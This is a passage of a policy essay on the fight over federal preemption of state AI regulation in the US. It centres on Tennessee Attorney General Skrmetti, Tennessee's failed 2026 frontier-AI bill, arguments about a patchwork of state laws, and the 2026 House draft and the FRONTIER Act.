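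### The Republican split

Cruz championed the moratorium in the Senate. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) names Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios among its supporters and describes it as the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta. Most Republican governors opposed it, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* (Hodges and Cochrane, 2025), another Heritage commentary, describes the moratorium's defeat as a victory of the "pro-family right" over the "tech right".

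Some conservatives who opposed the moratorium still wanted limits on state regulation. Cochrane calls states laboratories of democracy, but he also wants Congress to limit laws modeled on California's and Colorado's. That would leave states with much less freedom than Brandeis defended, since Congress could stop an experiment because conservatives disliked it.

Hodges and Cochrane suggest letting states and the federal government compete to offer "AI charters". A company that met a charter's conditions, on child safety for example, would get some protection from civil lawsuits. If xAI chartered its Grok model in Texas, California could not impose stricter rules on the matters the charter covered. States could still experiment, and companies would avoid conflicting rules. But companies would choose which state's rules applied to them, and many would probably choose the most lenient. Hodges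 and Cochrane would add minimum federal protections to prevent this, but Californians would still be living under rules that Texas wrote.

Blackburn (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, sees state experiments as the first stage of national policy. States act quickly when a problem appears, and Congress can later adopt the best of their approaches as a national standard. This view makes it easier to reconcile Skrmetti's praise of laboratories with his wish for a single set of rules, but much of the states' freedom to differ would eventually end. By April 2026 she was promoting her own national AI bill. Mitchell (2026), in *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump’s Federal AI Guidebook*, contrasts the bill's strict protections for children with a rival approach that would override state rules with only minimal safeguards. So Blackburn accepts preemption if the federal rules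 are strong enough.

Trump and Cruz argue for national rules mainly as a way to promote innovation and compete with China. The Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, makes a constitutional argument. Baker and Depp (2025), in *A Federal AI Moratorium Is the America-First Policy the Constitution Requires*, argue that AI is by nature interstate commerce, because a single use can involve people, companies and data centers in many states. The Framers gave Congress power over such commerce after states had obstructed one another's trade under the Articles of Confederation. Baker and Depp add that people who cannot vote in California should not have to obey its AI laws, an objection that should trouble Skrmetti because he wants Tennessee to govern itself.

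This is a good argument that Congress may preempt state AI laws, but the title claims that the Constitution requires it. The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce but doesn't require it to, and courts do not strike down every state law that affects people elsewhere. Baker and Depp also argue that no regulator can foresee how AI will develop, and that progress comes from trial and error in the market. But uncertainty about which rules will work is also a reason to let several states try different ones. They would answer that a national framework should impose very few rules.

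### Tennessee's bill on advanced AI

In 2026 Tennessee's Republican legislators had a chance to use the authority Skrmetti had defended. Senator Ken Yager's bill, SB 2171, would have required AI developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for preventing catastrophes such as mass deaths, according to BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026). Companies with at least $25 million in revenue and a chatbot with a million monthly users would have had to publish plans for protecting children. Both kinds of company would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general, which would have given Skrmetti information he might otherwise have to demand in an investigation.

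NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, called the bill's requirements vague and argued that forcing companies to publish safety plans raised serious First Amendment concerns. MultiState reported that Yager defended the rules on advanced models before one Senate committee on 24 March. On 7 April he told another committee that, after a phone call that morning, he was cutting parts of the bill at the White House's suggestion, and that it now regulated "only chatbots". Some sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) considered the White House's contacts with legislators inappropriate pressure, while another described them as part of broader policy discussions.

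The accounts differ on how much the legislators removed. A week later, StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) still listed large AI developers among the companies the bill covered. It quoted an analyst from the nonprofit Secure AI Project confirming that the White House had reviewed the bill. The analyst also pointed to a clause under which state officials could accept compliance with a comparable federal standard for reporting incidents, so the bill already allowed for Congress to take over some of the regulation.

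The bill failed despite these concessions. On 15 April the Senate sent its version back to committee. The House passed its own the next day by 94 votes to 0, but LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) records no Senate vote on it, and TACIR confirms that the bill did not pass. White House pressure clearly weakened the bill and may have helped defeat it, though industry opposition may also have mattered. The only chatbot rule that passed that session forbids companies from presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional.

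Tennessee had the legal authority to go ahead, but its legislators gave up much of their bill at the request of a president from their own party. In Utah, a bill on advanced AI by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia died after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Fiefia still went on to oust a sitting state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

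## The argument against a patchwork of state laws, and Skrmetti's answers

The White House pressed legislators in Tennessee and Utah as part of its effort to get a single national policy on AI. Critics of state regulation call the alternative a patchwork, meaning many differing state laws that one company must obey at once. Skrmetti accepts more of their argument than one might expect from his campaign against the moratorium, and one of his remarks supports their argument.

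### The case for one national policy

Darrell Issa, a California Republican, argued for national rules at a September 2025 hearing he chaired, recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). He said that every state had adopted some AI regulation and that about a thousand pieces of state legislation would leave the industry unable to plan. Companies, he said, would stop prioritizing technology they could not be sure of releasing. He added that even technical experts can't predict where AI is heading, and he wanted it regulated as lightly as the internet was in the 1990s.

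When Trump signed the executive order in December 2025, he said companies need "one source of approval or disapproval" and can't go to fifty. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) says the order followed months of lobbying led by OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Insurance Journal reports that all three, along with Meta, have called for national standards.

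Technology companies object to more than the number of state laws. Bloomberg Government also reports that they have largely opposed state efforts, particularly in California and New York, to hold them accountable for harm from products such as chatbots. A company concerned only about differences between states would be satisfied with a strict national law.

Trump's talk of approval is also a poor description of the state laws. The California laws covered by Insurance Journal require companies to disclose information about their training data and provide ways to detect AI-generated content. Major developers must also explain how they plan to prevent catastrophes. These requirements burden companies, but they don't make a company get approval before releasing a product.

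Issa's figure of a thousand needs similar care, because most bills, including Tennessee's on advanced models, never become law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) counts three state laws for developers of the most advanced models. But even a few laws can be awkward to follow together. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that states still disagree on key definitions and on what their rules should cover.

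Hank Johnson of Georgia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, answered Issa by describing the drive home from Washington, when the speed limit changes at state lines and drivers adjust. The comparison makes the problem look too easy, because an AI company has users in every state at once and would rather not build a separate version of its chatbot for each.

Johnson had a better point about how much a federal ban might override. Under common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case, an injured person can sue a careless company even if no legislature has passed a law about its product. Johnson cited *Riegel v. Medtronic*, in which the Supreme Court read a federal bar on state "requirements" for medical devices as covering common-law duties too. He feared that preempting state AI laws would also block lawsuits against chatbot companies. The 2025 moratorium exempted generally applicable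 laws, which probably would have protected ordinary negligence suits, so Johnson overstated the danger. Even so, *Riegel* is a good reason for Congress to write such an exception clearly.

### What compliance costs

Critics say that a patchwork of state laws hurts small companies most. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks state laws could overwhelm a young industry. Neither he nor Trump estimated the cost in the warnings that Bloomberg Government reports, and Issa gave no estimate in his opening statement.

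The argument is plausible even without a figure, because a start-up with ten employees needs a lawyer to read each new state law, just as Google does. Exempting small companies helps less if every state sets a different size threshold, because the start-up must still work out which laws cover it. Not every small company wants preemption, though. Johnson entered a statement from Bria AI into the hearing record, titled "Don't Ban State AI Laws".

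Skrmetti responds to worries about burdensome law by favoring a few clear prohibitions. On the Steptoe podcast, he cited sexual chatbot conversations with eight-year-olds as conduct that is never a gray area. Few companies could claim not to understand a ban on such conversations. But his most general advice to companies was to "act like a parent", which a lawyer would struggle to turn into a list of requirements and fifty attorneys general might interpret in quite different ways.

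He also encourages companies to explain how they are trying to comply with different states' laws. Attorneys general and their staffs meet often, and industry representatives attend many of the meetings. Skrmetti finds some of this lobbying annoying and a little inconsistent with his legal role, but he understands why a company would want to avoid a "56 sovereign entity swarm of litigation" from the states, the District of Columbia and the territories.

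Consultation works better for Meta than for a start-up, which may not have anyone to send. It may prevent some needless lawsuits, but a conversation in Nashville does not stop another state from suing or make the rules more uniform.

### When the strictest state decides

Asked how companies should deal with differing state regimes, Skrmetti told Steptoe that "the most aggressive or least reasonable states" usually drive company behavior, and that states requiring less are usually willing to go along. He was discussing enforcement in general, but the point applies well to AI. A company that trains one model for the whole country may find it cheaper to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere than to maintain a separate version for that state.

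This supports Issa's complaint about California, which has a larger economy than Italy and which he accused of rivaling the European Union as a regulator. He also entered into the record a Politico article whose headline quoted a Trump adviser as saying, "We don't want California to set rules for AI across the country". By Skrmetti's account, California can often do roughly that, which strengthens Baker and Depp's objection on behalf of people who cannot vote there.

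If companies follow California's rule in Tennessee as well, nobody can compare the two states to see whether the rule works. That also weakens Skrmetti's argument for states as laboratories.

However, his remark weakens another part of the case against state laws. A company that can satisfy every state by following the strictest rule has one demanding standard to meet, rather than fifty incompatible ones. Critics may still dislike that standard, but then they object far more to California's policy and influence than to the number of states.

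A harder problem is when obeying one state's law means breaking another's. Suppose one state required chatbot companies to check users' ages against an identity document, while another banned them from collecting such documents. No single chatbot could comply with both laws. Skrmetti thinks such conflicts are uncommon, though he acknowledges that Republican and Democratic states sometimes want very different things. When they do, he says, it may be best to "get a court to tell you what you need to do".

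A court can decide what each state's law means and whether it is valid, but if both laws are valid, the company must still offer two versions or leave one of the states. Lawsuits are also slow, and PYMNTS points out that prolonged uncertainty about what the law allows can discourage investment.

Companies also cannot count on courts to stop a large state from influencing the others. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. People who object to California's influence must therefore rely mainly on Congress.

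### Competition with China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who attended the signing of the executive order, told reporters, "It is pass/fail versus China." Issa argued that Chinese companies copy American technology quickly, so the United States can keep its lead only if it innovates much faster than it regulates.

Skrmetti told Steptoe that the competition could affect human society for centuries and is a reason not to overregulate.

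But the China argument is an argument against any burdensome rules, state or federal. A strict act of Congress could slow American companies as much as a strict California law. The argument also applies to some state laws far better than others. A rule about how companies train their most advanced models might delay the next model, but it is hard to see how banning nudification tools or restricting rent-setting software would help China.

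Issa said at the hearing that the United States was ahead in both hardware and software. State laws had therefore not yet ended that lead, although many were too new to have had much effect. His warning would have been much more persuasive if his opening statement had named a model that a state law had delayed.

### The federal law Skrmetti would accept

Skrmetti's ideal is a single set of rules that states help enforce, and he asked for federal action well before the moratorium. In 2023, he and 22 other attorneys general wrote to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy. They asked it to promote transparency, reliable testing, and government oversight and enforcement for high-risk uses of AI, according to *Attorney General Skrmetti Urges Federal Agency to Prioritize Transparent, Risk-Based Approach*,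 from the Tennessee Attorney General's Office.

His positions on children's online safety show more clearly what he wants from Congress. In February 2026 he joined 39 other attorneys general in supporting the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act, which would set a federal minimum by including a duty of care toward minors and letting states strengthen their own protections. They objected to the House version because its "expansive preemption language" could prevent states from going further. In *Attorney General Skrmetti Urges Congress to Pass Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), published by the Tennessee Attorney General's Office, Skrmetti praised the Senate for combining strong national standards with respect for states' ability to respond to new threats.

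In May, Tennessee and three other states sponsored the letter against the House KIDS Act. Skrmetti said the bill would "hand Big Tech a shield instead of setting a standard", and called for a duty of care. Forty-four attorneys general signed the letter, including Republicans from Alabama, Kansas and South Carolina. Only two Republicans had signed the December comment to the FCC, so his fellow Republican attorneys general seem readier to resist preemption when a bill concerns children.

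These letters are in tension with Skrmetti's wish for one set of rules. If the Senate bill became law, states could add to it, and companies would still face different requirements in different states. He might accept a ban on stricter state rules once Congress had passed strong enough ones, and want states to be free to add to federal law until then. But on the podcast he said only that the ideal rules would "make sense" and be ones everybody can agree to, not how strong they would have to be.

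A duty of care also fits awkwardly with his preference for clear limits, because a court usually decides which precautions were reasonable only after someone has been hurt. That flexibility is useful when products change quickly, but it means companies know less in advance about what they must do. If fifty attorneys general enforced the same federal duty, they could also interpret it differently, which would bring back some of the patchwork, at least until appeals courts settled the duty's meaning.

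### The June 2026 House draft

A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 comes closer to Skrmetti's ideal than the moratorium did. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft's main safety duties would fall on developers of advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as the death or injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. They would also explain how they protect their models from theft and respond to serious safety incidents. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

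In exchange, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people and companies use the models. Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. The office also said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois, while letting state attorneys general enforce the new federal standards.

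Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the minimum protections in state law into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". That is a fair test for California, New York and Illinois, which have laws on advanced models that could be preempted. Tennessee has no comparable law, so Skrmetti would gain federal rules to enforce.

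LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for the most advanced AI systems, but opposed passing it as written. It recommended narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The draft answers Skrmetti's complaint that Congress was offering nothing in place of state law. However, the line between development and use could be hard to draw. The draft would probably have overridden Tennessee's abandoned felony proposal on AI that encourages suicide, because that proposal regulated training. A law against offering such a chatbot to children would have a better chance of surviving. But a company might argue that this law also regulated development, because the company could comply only by changing how it trained the model.

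The Tennessee Attorney General's Office's *Newsroom* lists no statement on the draft among its summer 2026 announcements, so Skrmetti's view has to be inferred. State enforcement would appeal to him. His opposition to the KIDS Act suggests he would resist any reading of "development" broad enough to cover child-safety laws.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes it as drawn from the June draft. Its requirements include independent audits and vary with the developer's size. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors intend its uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

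Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a weak one on electricity costs. As of early December, Congress had still not passed a law preempting state AI rules.

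Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the result won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that Trump could veto a heavy-handed law and sees an opening for light regulation.

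A compromise between Trump and a Democratic Congress could force Skrmetti to choose between his aims. In June, the White House offered child-safety laws in exchange for preemption. A compromise on those terms might give him the duty of care he wants but take away the states' freedom to go further.

### Colorado's tort law and national energy policy

On energy policy, Skrmetti has objected to one state's influence over the rest. On 28 May 2026, two days after announcing Tennessee's opposition to the KIDS Act, the Tennessee Attorney General's Office said it had filed a brief in the U.S. Supreme Court against Colorado local governments. The office accused them of trying to use Colorado's tort law, which lets people sue over injuries, "to control energy policy nationwide". The announcement does not mention AI, and the comparison that follows is not Skrmetti's.

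The two positions seem to conflict. Skrmetti accepts that the strictest states often determine how companies behave everywhere, but he objects when Colorado's law might do this to energy producers. Tennessee has also used its consumer protection law to seek changes to Instagram, which people use in every state. The Colorado governments could say, as Tennessee did about Instagram, that they are responding to harm within their borders.

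The positions are more consistent if the test is whether a company can comply with a state's rule in that state alone. Meta can change the settings on teenagers' accounts in Tennessee without changing them in Ohio. An energy company may not be able to limit its changes to Colorado if a Colorado court holds it liable for what it produces and sells across the country. Skrmetti could therefore defend state rules on products that residents use while opposing state control over conduct outside the state.

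Applied to AI, that test would let Tennessee decide what a chatbot may say to children in Tennessee, but would give it a weaker claim to decide how a California company trains a model for the whole country. Obernolte and Trahan's draft makes a similar distinction, so Skrmetti's argument about Colorado gives him a reason to accept at least part of the preemption they propose.
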